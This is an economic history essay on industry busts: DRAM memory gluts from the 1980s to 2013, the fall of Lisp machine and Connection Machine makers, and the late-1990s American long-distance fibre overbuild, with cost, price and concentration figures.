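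The high prices did not bring back the American companies that had left, but they helped Micron, whose sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. They also encouraged South Korean companies, which were not part of the agreement. Korean makers' share of world 1M chip production rose from 2 per cent in 1987 to 15 per cent in 1989.

### Why makers keep producing at a loss

Fab owners, like owners of AI chips, have a reason to keep operating as long as the price covers their running costs. Flamm's cost estimates for the 1M chip show how far the price had to fall before closing a fab made sense. Including overheads, processing a wafer (the silicon disc on which a fab makes many chips at once) cost about $530, the factory and its equipment added $326 per wafer, and packaging and testing cost about $1 per chip.

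If each wafer yields 200 good chips, the running cost is about $3.67 per chip, and the full cost including the factory is $5.30. At any price in between, the maker loses money on each chip but would lose more by stopping production. Stopping also wouldn't recover the $250–500 million it spent developing the chip.

Makers also have reason to continue because they learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more. As much as 90 per cent of the early output of a new chip may be defective, but with experience that share can fall below 10 per cent. Irwin and Klenow find that unit cost fell by about 20 per cent on average each time experience doubled. They had no direct cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition.

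A company also learns from its rivals' production, but it learns about three times as much from each chip it makes itself. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which company A has made 20 million and company B 10 million. If a chip made by another company counts as 0.3 of a company's own, A has the experience of 44 million chips and B of 37 million, so A's costs should be about 5 per cent lower. If companies learned nothing from their rivals, A would have twice B's experience and its costs would be 20 per cent lower.

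A maker that stops production during a slump therefore gives up some of its future cost advantage. Avoiding that loss can justify a price that looks like dumping. In Flamm's model of the industry, companies sell a new chip below its current cost even when none of them is trying to ruin a competitor.

Other research suggests that this learning effect is weaker than it sounds. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the gains to deliberate engineering work rather than to production volume alone, so a company that keeps its fab running but sacks its engineers may learn very little. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds that learning effects are smaller after accounting for companies that make several products, and that they are largest early in a chip's life. Learning is therefore a better reason to keep making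 a chip at a loss when the chip is new than when it is old.

Experience with one generation was also of limited use for the next. Irwin and Klenow find a meaningful benefit in only two of seven cases. Seven new companies entered the market with the 64K chip, as five existing ones left. As long as newcomers could afford to develop a chip and build a fab, a bust could remove companies without permanently shrinking the industry. Entry became harder as costs rose. By 1992, industry estimates for the future 256M chip had reached about $1 billion for research and another $1 billion for the factory.

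### Four more busts, 1996 to 2012

Demand for personal computers kept memory scarce in the early 1990s, and makers in Japan, Korea and Taiwan built many new fabs. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) finds that DRAM prices fell by only 11.9 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995, and then by 64 per cent a year from late 1995 to late 1998, enough to reduce the price of $100 worth of memory to less than $5.

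Micron lost more than $200 million in its 1998 fiscal year but could still afford to buy the memory business of Texas Instruments, the only other large American seller. In 1999 Hyundai took over LG's chip business under pressure from the Korean government, which wanted fewer, stronger companies after the Asian financial crisis. That year NEC and Hitachi also combined their DRAM operations in the company that became Elpida.

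The next crash followed the end of the dot-com boom. A 128-megabit chip cost well over $10 in the middle of 2000 and about $1 by late 2001. Worldwide DRAM revenue fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $11 billion in 2001. Hyundai's chip company, now called Hynix, lost about 5 trillion won, or nearly $4 billion. Toshiba gave up commodity DRAM and sold its American factory to Micron.

In 2006 memory makers expected Microsoft's new Windows Vista to increase the memory in each computer, and they built large fabs to meet the extra demand. The increase was smaller than they had hoped. The price of a 512-megabit chip fell from about $6 at the end of 2006 to about $1 a year later, and then the financial crisis reduced demand further. Micron lost more than $3 billion over its 2008 and 2009 fiscal years, and Hynix lost more than 4 trillion won in 2008.

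Qimonda, a German company once part of Siemens and the last European DRAM maker, filed for insolvency in January 2009 after a €325 million rescue plan collapsed. Unlike most bankruptcies, this helped clear the glut, because Qimonda's main DRAM factories did not return to the memory market under a new owner. Texas Instruments bought some of the equipment for $172.5 million and used it to make analogue chips.

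Elpida was by then the last Japanese maker. Its costs were largely in yen, which was unusually strong, while memory was priced in dollars worldwide. The price of a typical computer memory chip fell by more than half in 2011, as people bought tablets instead of personal computers. Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of about ¥448 billion, or $5.5 billion. In July 2013 Micron, one of its main competitors, completed its purchase of Elpida for ¥200 billion, less than half of what Elpida owed. Most of the money went to Elpida's creditors in instalments, and Micron kept the factory in Hiroshima running.

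### Rescues and price-fixing

Some companies survived these busts because governments or lenders did not let them fail. The merger with LG had left Hynix with huge debts just before the 2001 crash. Its creditors, including banks owned by the Korean state, extended its loans and exchanged some of the debt for shares. In April 2002 Hynix's board rejected an offer from Micron to buy its memory business for about $3 billion in shares. The United States and the European Union decided that the creditors' rescue was an unfair subsidy. In 2003 the United States imposed a duty of about 44 per cent on Hynix's chips, and the European Union imposed one of about 35 per cent.

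The rescue probably prolonged the glut, since Hynix's fabs kept running and competitors had to sell at lower prices. But Hynix was profitable again by 2004. It became SK Hynix after SK Telecom took control in 2012, and it is now a major maker of the HBM that AI chips need. A strict policy of letting weak companies fail would have eliminated Hynix. Micron might have made good use of Hynix's factories and engineers, though, so it is impossible to say whether memory technology would have been worse.

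Other governments tried similar policies with less success. Japan put ¥30 billion of public money into Elpida in 2009, but the company failed less than three years later.

Some DRAM makers also fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon (which later spun off Qimonda) and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to doing so at various times between 1999 and 2002. Samsung was fined $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Micron also took part but avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for similar conduct.

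The conspirators discussed the prices they would quote to large computer makers. These discussions covered much of the market, because companies sell 75 to 80 per cent of DRAM by contract, according to Tezzaron, a memory technology company. The conspiracy did not prevent a crash in 2001, when revenue fell by about 60 per cent, but it may have made the fall a little smaller or the recovery faster. Because of the conspiracy, DRAM prices in these years are an unreliable guide to what it cost to make a chip.

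### Samsung's investment in downturns

Samsung started selling 64K chips in 1984, just before the market collapsed. It lost money for several years but continued to build, and when the shortage came in 1988 it had chips to sell. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM maker.

The lead times that cause gluts can also benefit a company that builds during a slump, because its new fab may open when demand has recovered and competitors have no new fabs. Equipment makers also have fewer orders in a slump, so they may offer better prices and faster delivery.

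Samsung used several of these investments to move to larger wafers. In 1993 it opened the first large DRAM line for wafers 200 millimetres across, when most of the industry used 150. A 200-millimetre wafer has 78 per cent more area, but the processing cost rises by much less, so each chip is cheaper to make. During the 2001 slump Samsung started moving to 300-millimetre wafers, which have more than twice the area of 200-millimetre ones.

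Investing in a downturn did not always work. Infineon moved to 300-millimetre wafers in the same slump, and Qimonda, which inherited its memory business, was bankrupt seven years later. Samsung could cover losses in memory with profits from phones, televisions and other chips. The companies that could afford to invest in a slump were usually the ones most likely to survive it anyway. Samsung's history is therefore good evidence that a company with plenty of money can gain from a bust, but weaker evidence that the timing of its investment made the difference.

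### How many makers were left

In the counts here, a maker is a company that sells its own DRAM on the open market. A joint venture counts as part of its parent, and a company that makes memory only for its own computers, as IBM did, does not count.

Irwin and Klenow identify 32 companies that sold DRAM at some time between 1974 and 1992, with an average of 18 selling each generation. After Micron bought Elpida in 2013, three large makers remained (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron), along with a few small ones, mainly Nanya and Winbond in Taiwan. According to Flamm, the three largest makers already had 80 to 90 per cent of world sales by 2011.

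Counting companies gives a tiny one the same weight as Samsung, so economists often use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. In Flamm's figures, the index was 0.092 for 64K chips in 1984, equivalent to about 11 equal-sized companies, and 0.078 for 256K chips in 1989, equivalent to about 13. With market shares of roughly 40, 27 and 27 per cent, as in the years after 2013, the index would be about 0.31, equivalent to just over three.

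The 1985 crash drove out most of the American makers but did not make the industry more concentrated, because smaller Japanese companies and Korean newcomers took their place. The number of makers fell most in the later busts, when a new generation of chips cost far more to develop and few newcomers replaced the companies that left.

### Whether memory improved more slowly

The table shows how fast DRAM prices changed, adjusted for the greater capacity of newer chips. The figures come from a presentation by Flamm. Those up to 1999 use worldwide average selling prices, and the later ones use contract prices of Korean exports.

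| Period | Average annual change in price |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −45.5% |
| 1980–1985 | −43.5% |
| 1985–1990 | −24.7% |
| 1990–1995 | −17.4% |
| 1995–1999 | −46.4% |
| 1999–2005 | −28.9% |
| 2005–2011 | −37.9% |
| 2011–2016 | +2.3% |

Prices fell more slowly in the decade after the 1985 crash, but new technology kept arriving on schedule. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new manufacturing process about every three years, and each one halved the area needed for a circuit element. Production of the 1M chip began in 1984 and grew quickly during the slump.

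If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, halving the area of a circuit every three years reduces its cost by about 21 per cent a year. DRAM prices also fell by an average of 21 per cent a year between 1985 and 1995. Before 1985 they had fallen much faster, because makers also improved their circuit designs and competed away their profits. The match between the two rates may be a coincidence, but it suggests that after 1985 buyers still got the benefit of smaller circuits and lost most of the gains from better designs and competition.

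Trade disputes, which Flamm blames for the slow decade, can't be the whole explanation, because processor prices also started falling more slowly. Flamm had earlier estimated that processor prices fell by 37.5 per cent a year in 1975–85 and 26.7 per cent a year in 1985–94, while the annual decline for DRAM slowed from 40.4 to 19.9 per cent. Processors had no comparable crash or minimum-price agreement, so perhaps half of the DRAM slowdown came from something that affected both. The rest more likely came from the bust, the agreement and the restricted competition that followed.

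In the late 1990s, by contrast, makers started introducing new processes every two years instead of three, and they kept that pace through the busts of 1996–98 and 2001. Flamm traces the change to the early 1990s, when SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared timetable for new technology to help American companies compete. The losses of the 1980s may therefore have contributed indirectly to faster progress much later.

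Growth in the capacity of a DRAM chip did slow after 1998. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, which notes that capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades. After 1998 it doubled every two years, so annual growth fell from 59 to 41 per cent. But growth in capacity per dollar did not necessarily slow. The older generations usually needed larger chips, whereas doubling the capacity every two years leaves the chip the same size if a new process halves the area of each circuit element in that time.

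The long decline in prices stopped after 2011, just when Elpida failed and the industry came down to three large makers, so consolidation is an obvious possible cause. The starting date exaggerates the change, because prices at the end of 2011 were unusually low, but the low starting price can't explain all of it. If prices had otherwise been falling by 20 per cent a year, the 2011 price would have had to be less than a third of its normal level to produce the figure in the table. Bergal (2020) finds a smaller change using the price per gigabyte, which fell by 12 to 15 per cent a year from 2010. It had fallen by an average of 33 to 36 per cent a year over the previous decades, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*.

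Physical limits were also becoming serious. A DRAM cell stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. As the cell gets narrower, makers have to build the capacitor taller and thinner, which gets increasingly difficult. Micron regularly told investors in its presentations that these limits were slowing growth.

Prices also began to fall more slowly for other kinds of chips, in industries that had not just lost most of their companies in a series of busts. Flamm reports that the price of having chips made by a contract manufacturer fell by 16 per cent in 2005 but by only 8 per cent in 2010. According to official American figures, the price of processors fell by about 3 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015, compared with nearly 50 per cent a year around 2000, though some economists dispute those figures.

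Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, is a closer comparison because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also make it. Korean export prices for flash fell by 12.7 per cent a year between 2011 and 2016, while those for DRAM rose slightly. Flash makers had got around the physical limits of their chips by stacking memory cells vertically, and DRAM makers had no equivalent technique. Flash also had more competitors, including Toshiba, so some of the difference may still come from competition.

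## Lisp machines and parallel supercomputers, 1980 to 1995

The first computers sold specifically for AI were Lisp machines, named after the programming language that most American AI researchers used in the 1980s. Annual sales reached about $200 million in 1986, but by 1993 the leading maker was bankrupt and its main rivals had left the business. In 1994 two makers of parallel supercomputers, which divide a problem among many processors, also went bankrupt. Both industries depended heavily on research funding from the American military.

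### What a Lisp machine did

Around 1980, researchers usually shared a large computer. At MIT's AI laboratory, 15 people shared a machine with two megabytes of memory, according to Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Weinreb co-founded Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines. DEC's PDP-10, the standard machine for AI research, also limited each program to about a megabyte of memory, too little for many AI programs.

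Lisp was hard to run quickly on ordinary computers. A Lisp variable can hold a number, a word or a list, and its type may be unknown until the program runs. Before adding two values, an ordinary computer needed extra instructions to check that both were numbers. A Lisp machine stored a type tag with each value (four of every 32 bits in the original design), and its circuits checked the tags automatically.

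Lisp programs also create and discard lists constantly, so the computer has to keep finding memory that the program no longer needs, which is called garbage collection. Lisp machines had special instructions for this, and programs took up less memory on them. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the example of a short function that took 576 bits on a PDP-10 and 160 on MIT's prototype.

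A Lisp machine gave one person about the speed of a shared mainframe. In timings collected in *TAK.TIM* (1983), a Symbolics 3600 ran a small test program in 0.63 seconds. The best time listed for a DEC mainframe at MIT was 0.68 seconds, and a VAX-11/780, a popular smaller computer, took 1.1 seconds. The Lisp machine also had windows, a mouse and a high-resolution display, which were rare in 1982. A programmer could pause a running program, fix it and let it continue.

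### Who bought them

In 1980, former members of the MIT laboratory founded two competing companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. Xerox and Texas Instruments (TI) later sold their own Lisp machines.

Most buyers were universities and corporate research laboratories that wanted to write AI software. Symbolics also promoted its machines for chip design, animation and industrial automation. Weinreb says the company knew it needed a second group of customers, who would buy machines to run programs that someone else had written. But only one software company, ICAD, ever made a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines.

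The American military paid for much of the research. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing, which *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme to advance machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that in March 1984 the agency approved buying 30 Symbolics 3600s for $2.76 million, or about $92,000 each after a discount of about 35 per cent. The full price was therefore around $140,000.

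DARPA had spent more than $8 million on over 100 Lisp machines by the end of 1985. That was small compared with Symbolics' revenue of $114 million in fiscal 1986. But Weinreb says many other customers bought their machines with DARPA research grants, so the company depended on the agency for more than its direct purchases.

### The collapse after 1986

Phillips puts Symbolics' share of the 1986 market at 58 per cent, LMI's at 13, TI's at 12 and Xerox's at 9. Symbolics' product sales then fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its revenue from training, consulting and other services rose from $12.6 million to $25.5 million over the same period, so existing customers were still using their machines. The price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 in 1981 to $40,000 by 1987.

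LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, having raised $40 million and never made a profit. Symbolics lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987, according to an engineering news article that Horton copied to an online forum (*Re*, 1988). Xerox moved its Lisp business into a separate company in 1988 and closed it the next year. TI stopped selling its Explorer machines in 1991. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 27 January 1993, according to its *Debtor’s Motion to Dismiss*.

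Lisp machines were still improving quickly as their sales fell. In March 1988 TI introduced the microExplorer, an Apple Macintosh with a Lisp processor added, for $15,000 to $25,000. It was about two and a half times as fast as the $40,000 Explorer of 1984. Performance per dollar therefore rose four- to sevenfold in four years, or roughly 40 to 60 per cent a year.

### Price and speed of the workstation

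The main competition came from workstations, powerful single-user computers made by companies such as Sun Microsystems. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's researchers began choosing Suns over Lisp machines in early 1986. The agency bought 23 in February and had 45 on order by June. Even after DARPA's discount, a Lisp machine cost three to four times as much as a new workstation. The agency had paid about $55,000 each for its second batch of Symbolics machines, so a Sun would have cost roughly $14,000 to $18,000.

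The Suns were also becoming fast. *Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal document from December 1987, compares several machines on standard Lisp tests. It comes from GigaMos Systems, which had bought what remained of LMI and was developing a new Lisp processor. The table gives some of the results in seconds. Those for the Symbolics 3600 are from the faster version of that machine.

| Test | Symbolics 3600 | TI Explorer II | Sun-3 | Sun-4 |
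|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated function calls | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Proving a theorem | 9.40 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Following links between data | 35.3 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 6.5 |
| Solving a peg puzzle | 117.0 | 81.0 | 71.8 | 28.1 |

On these tests the Sun-3 was 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics machine, and the newer Sun-4 was about three to five times as fast. The comparison favors the Suns because their programs declared the type of each variable in advance, which let the computer skip checks that a Lisp machine made automatically. GigaMos expected that without these declarations the Suns would take several times as long as the Explorer II. On a test with many decimal calculations, the Sun-3 took 69 seconds and the Symbolics machine took four. The Symbolics 3600 was also an old design by 1987.

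But at a third of the price, a Sun was better value if it ran at more than a third of the speed. It could also run the growing range of programs written for Unix, the operating system that most workstations used. According to the article that Horton copied, the best Lisp machines were still faster than workstations in 1988 but had lost sales to them because workstations were much cheaper.

Better software had also reduced the advantage of special hardware. The programmer Paul Graham, quoted by Lemonodor (2007), recalled that a commercial version of Lisp ran as fast on Suns as Symbolics' version did on Symbolics machines. Graham said he switched mainly because he found Lisp machines needlessly complicated.

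Sun used processors that chip companies could sell in large numbers, while Symbolics designed its own for a small market. Phillips estimates that Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 3600 and its variants. DARPA and TI each put $6 million into developing a compact Lisp machine with a single-chip processor. That $12 million would add $6,000 to the cost of each machine if spread over 2,000 machines, but only $12 if spread over a million.

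### Was there an oversupply?

Symbolics expanded too much. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices near Boston and in Los Angeles, expecting growth that never came. It could not find tenants to take over the leases because other companies had spare office space too. Competition also pushed prices down. TI won an order for 400 machines from another MIT laboratory at a price that neither Symbolics nor LMI could match.

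But overcapacity was probably not the main problem. If it had been, prices and sales should have recovered once production fell. Memory chips were scarce again within three years of the 1985 crash, whereas no shortage of Lisp machines followed the bust, even after most of the makers had left. A company that survived the slump would have found that its old customers had bought workstations.

A loss of interest in AI also hurt sales. Many customers had bought Lisp machines to build expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Companies had promised too much for these programs, and Weinreb dates the backlash to around 1988. DARPA's researchers had switched to Suns two years earlier, before budget cuts reduced the agency's computer purchases. It therefore seems that workstations started the bust by displacing Lisp machines, and that the backlash made it worse.

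Graylin and colleagues put more blame on Symbolics' management. In 1987 the company spent twice the industry average on research and development, and it insisted on making its own monitors and other equipment that it could have bought. Better managers might have saved Symbolics as a software company. Saving the Lisp machine would have been harder, since Xerox and TI were much larger companies and gave up on it sooner.

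Roland and Shiman criticise DARPA for filling its laboratories with machines that were about to become obsolete. Ronald Ohlander, who ran the purchasing programme, replied that the agency had bought what researchers asked for. Either way, some of the country's best-informed computer users failed to predict the market two years ahead.

### The Connection Machine

DARPA also funded new kinds of parallel computer. Most computers at the time had one processor, which fetched data from a separate memory, worked on it and sent back the result. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, thought that moving data back and forth wasted too much time. His Connection Machine had 65,536 simple processors, each with its own small memory. All of them carried out the same instruction at once on different data. To smooth a picture, for example, each processor could average one pixel with the pixels around it.

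Hillis helped found Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine. Early the next year DARPA approved $3 million for a version with a quarter of the processors and an option to pay $1.65 million more for the full machine. The company used the award to help raise another $16 million from private investors. It finished the smaller machine in May 1985, ahead of schedule, and the full one by the end of the year.

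Thinking Machines' revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, but its best annual profit was $1 million. It lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Kendall Square Research, another maker of parallel supercomputers, also filed that year, according to Phillips.

Roland and Shiman give two figures, 125 and 150, for the number of Connection Machines sold. DARPA bought at least 24, and commercial customers bought only about a tenth of the total. The end of the Cold War threatened the government spending that Thinking Machines relied on, while Cray Research and Intel were selling their own parallel machines.

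The machines were also very hard to program, and many apparently sat idle in laboratories that had no suitable software. A lower price would not have made them easier to program. Workstations did not displace the Connection Machine as directly as they had the Lisp machine. Thinking Machines seems to have suffered more from having few commercial customers and depending on the government.

Gilliam notes that some people consider DARPA's support for Thinking Machines a success and others an abject failure. The Connection Machine met the agency's goal of showing that computers with thousands of processors could solve real problems, but DARPA's support did not create a company that could survive on commercial sales.

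### What survived

Parallel computing continued after the bankruptcies, but simple custom processors like those in the first Connection Machine did not become standard. Thinking Machines' own last model, introduced in 1992, instead used general-purpose processors of the SPARC design, which Sun had developed for its workstations. The method of giving many processors the same instruction later reappeared in graphics chips.

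DARPA also paid for Carnegie Mellon University's Warp, which passed data along a row of processors, as on an assembly line. The university and Intel then put each processor and its supporting parts on a single chip, and in 1990 they delivered the first full machines built from these chips.

Computer makers stopped designing general-purpose machines around Lisp, but many of the ideas remained in use. Garbage collection became standard in widely used languages such as Java and C#. Patrick Dussud, who had led much of TI's Lisp work, later directed Microsoft's work on the technology that runs C# programs. The Macintosh II connected its parts through NuBus, a design from MIT that TI also used in its Lisp machines. LMI's software for controlling industrial processes became the basis of a new company, Gensym, which was still in business in 1999.

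Laboratories kept using some of the hardware they already owned. Shortliffe lists 34 TI Explorers at a medical computing centre whose main shared computer was a Sun-4. By the late 1990s, an ordinary DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics' fastest chips.

The bust did little to slow the improvement in computing power available to AI researchers, because workstation makers could fund new processors from sales to a much larger market. But programmers lost some of the convenience of the Lisp machine. Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 to start a database company and later worked on an airline reservation system written in Lisp. He found the programming tools for that work acceptable but still wished he had a Lisp machine.

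## Long-distance fibre networks, 1996 to 2003

In the late 1990s more than a dozen American companies built or assembled national networks of optical fibre, glass strands that carry phone calls and internet traffic as pulses of laser light. They expected capacity to be scarce for years. By 2002 most of the fibre was unused, the price of a connection between New York and Los Angeles had fallen by more than 90 per cent in two years, and many of the companies were bankrupt.

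### A growth rate that was out of date

By 1996, web browsers had turned the internet into a consumer service, and that year a new Telecommunications Act opened local telephone markets to competition. Long-distance service was already competitive, so the Act mattered to fibre builders mainly because it promised them new customers. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that these changes in technology and regulation set off the boom and made forecasts highly uncertain and ultimately highly inaccurate.

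The best-known forecast was that internet traffic would keep doubling every 100 days. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the figure to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, gave the figure to a software company for a white paper in 1997, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), the department's footnote cited only a telephone interview with someone at J.D. Power, a market research firm.

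Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year. Internet traffic had once grown at roughly that rate. Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) estimates that it grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, or tenfold a year, but only doubled in 1997. It then roughly doubled every year. The table compares later estimates by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who then worked at AT&T, with what 100-day doubling would have produced from the end of 1997. Both columns show terabytes (trillions of bytes) carried by American internet backbones in December.

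| Year | Odlyzko's estimate | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 510,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6.4 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 81 million |

UUNet's own figures should have raised doubts. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell claimed consistent tenfold annual growth, but his slides showed the capacity of UUNet's American network growing sevenfold a year. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko projected the tenfold rate back to 1994. At that rate, UUNet's whole network would have been equivalent to about 2,000 miles of T1 line, a common business connection, which is not enough for one such line across the country.

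People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom said the figure had always referred to capacity and denied misleading anyone. Sevenfold annual growth is a doubling every 130 days, so the claim only moderately exaggerated how fast UUNet was expanding. But UUNet was expanding to meet orders from internet providers, who had presumably heard the same forecasts as everyone else, and their orders then looked like evidence that the forecasts were right.

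Carriers kept their traffic data secret, which made the claim hard to check. Odlyzko's *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges* (2010) nevertheless blames bubbles mainly on gullibility, whereas Couper and colleagues emphasise uncertainty. Odlyzko has the better case on traffic growth, because he and Coffman had published a good estimate before most of the construction began. Two years after that estimate, in *Internet growth*, he was still correcting people such as Reed Hundt, the former head of the federal telecom regulator, who had written that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. But nobody could have looked up how soon households would get fast connections or what they would do with them.

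### Nineteen national networks

Most builders laid their cables along railways, highways and gas pipelines, because new rights of way were too expensive. Qwest had started as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad, and Williams was a pipeline company. In cities they dug up the streets. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who recalled companies in Washington laying fibre next to cable a rival had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

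Hogendorn (*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, 2004) investigated how much of this expansion was new construction. Many companies leased fibre or space in conduit (the buried pipe that protects the cables) from rivals, or swapped access to their own for it. They drew these routes on their maps as if they had built them. Hogendorn used company filings, press releases and network maps to work out which route miles each company owned and which it shared, and counted 19 national networks by 2001.

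| | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total route miles, including shared ones | 104,444 | 396,125 |
| Owned route miles | 100,943 | 210,516 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized firms, by total miles | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized firms, by owned miles | 3.9 | 8.1 |

Sharing accounted for more than 60 per cent of the added miles. Hogendorn found that in 2001 Global Crossing owned none of the 20,000 route miles in its American network.

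Hogendorn also tested for pre-emption, in which companies expand early to discourage rivals from expanding. Using 101 yearly observations of companies past their first year, he checked whether unusually large expansions followed the pattern that pre-emption would produce. Small companies tended to expand when their rivals did, while those with more than about a tenth of the industry's miles tended to hold back. The results were consistent with pre-emption at three of his four thresholds for a large expansion when he included shared miles, but he rejected the pre-emption model at three of the four when he counted only owned miles.

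He concludes that the companies shared too much but did not overbuild as American railways had in the 19th century. A bankrupt railway's track stayed in place, and other railways still had to compete with it, but a court can cancel a lease of fibre. EPIK, a Florida company, shrank from 11,500 route miles to 1,244 in one year.

This argument is convincing about the number of competitors but less so about capacity. When a court cancels a lease, the fibre returns to the owner of the trench. Hogendorn's own index of industry revenue per owned mile also fell by a third between 1995 and 2001, so construction grew faster than revenue even without the shared miles. A route mile also counts the same whether the cable contains ten fibres or 400.

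### How better equipment deepened the glut

In the early 1990s a fibre usually carried a single laser signal. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many signals at once, each in a slightly different colour of light, and separates them at the other end. The owner has to buy lasers and amplifiers but can add capacity without digging to lay more cable.

Suppose a company needs to carry 20 gigabits (billion bits) a second on one route in 1997. Each pair of fibres, one for each direction, carries one signal of 2.5 gigabits, so the company uses eight pairs. It expects rapid growth and expands to 40 pairs. Four years later demand has quadrupled to 80 gigabits, which would take 32 of the 40 pairs with the old equipment. But new equipment can send 80 wavelengths down each fibre at 10 gigabits each, or 800 gigabits in total. One pair can now carry ten times what customers need, and the other 39 are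 spare.

Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the total length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold, while better equipment raised the capacity of each fibre 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, but demand grew only about fourfold.

Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of it. At the end of 1997 the internet used 10 per cent of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100 per cent a year. Private data lines and similar services used 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent, and voice calls used the other 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent. If total demand in 1997 is set at 100 units, four years at those rates would bring the internet to 160, private lines and similar services to 173 and voice to 66, or about 400 in total. If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days,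 the total would have grown roughly 2,500-fold, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have left a severe shortage.

The extra fibre would have only slightly exceeded what customers needed if equipment had stayed as it was in 1997. Technical progress created most of the surplus, although companies knew the equipment was improving and kept laying fibre. The surplus was also partly theoretical, since a fibre carries no data until its owner buys equipment to "light" it, and owners can add wavelengths one at a time.

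Estimates of how much fibre was in use vary with the definition. Dreazen cites an estimate of 2.7 per cent of installed fibre from the research firm TeleGeography. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* cites another TeleGeography estimate, that only 10 per cent of fibres carried traffic and that those used 10 per cent of their wavelengths, which would be 1 per cent of potential capacity. An analyst at another firm, RHK, estimated that internet traffic used 5 to 15 per cent of fully equipped backbone capacity.

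The lowest figures overstate the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so a company that is already digging one may sensibly lay a cable with as many as 432 fibres. Level 3, one of the new carriers, buried 12 conduits where others usually buried one or two, and left several empty so that it could add better fibre later. Networks also need some spare equipped capacity for busy periods and broken cables. The more serious waste came from digging several trenches along the same route and buying equipment years before anyone needed it.

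### Prices and bankruptcies

In 2000 a year's lease of a 155-megabit line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million. By early 2002 it cost less than $150,000, according to *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). Prices between major American and European cities had fallen by about 70 per cent a year for three years. Many companies had planned for prices to fall, but not this fast. A company that planned for a 20 per cent fall every year would expect to charge 51 per cent of its original price after three years. If prices fell by 70 per cent a year instead, it could charge less than 3 per cent of the original price.

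*Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002) attributes the price war partly to technical progress. The newest network usually had the lowest cost per bit, so late entrants undercut companies that had built earlier. Those companies matched the lower prices despite their higher costs. Carriers that urgently needed cash for debt payments sold capacity for less than it had cost to build.

Telecom companies worldwide had accumulated more than $1 trillion in debt, according to Noam (2006), and their capital spending fell by half. But customers kept buying telecom services. Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* puts American telecom revenue at $293 billion in 2000, $302 billion in 2001 and $294 billion in 2002. As in the earlier calculation for a glut, a small change in growth was enough to ruin equipment suppliers.

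Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion in debt. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. 360networks, Williams, XO, McLeodUSA and the European carrier KPNQwest also filed for bankruptcy.

WorldCom had also committed fraud. It paid other carriers to use their lines, an ordinary running cost, but recorded much of the expense as an investment. A $100 million fee should reduce that year's profit by $100 million, but treating it as an asset with a ten-year life reduces profit by only $10 million a year. Dreazen put the known irregularities at more than $7.4 billion in September 2002, and the total later reached about $11 billion.

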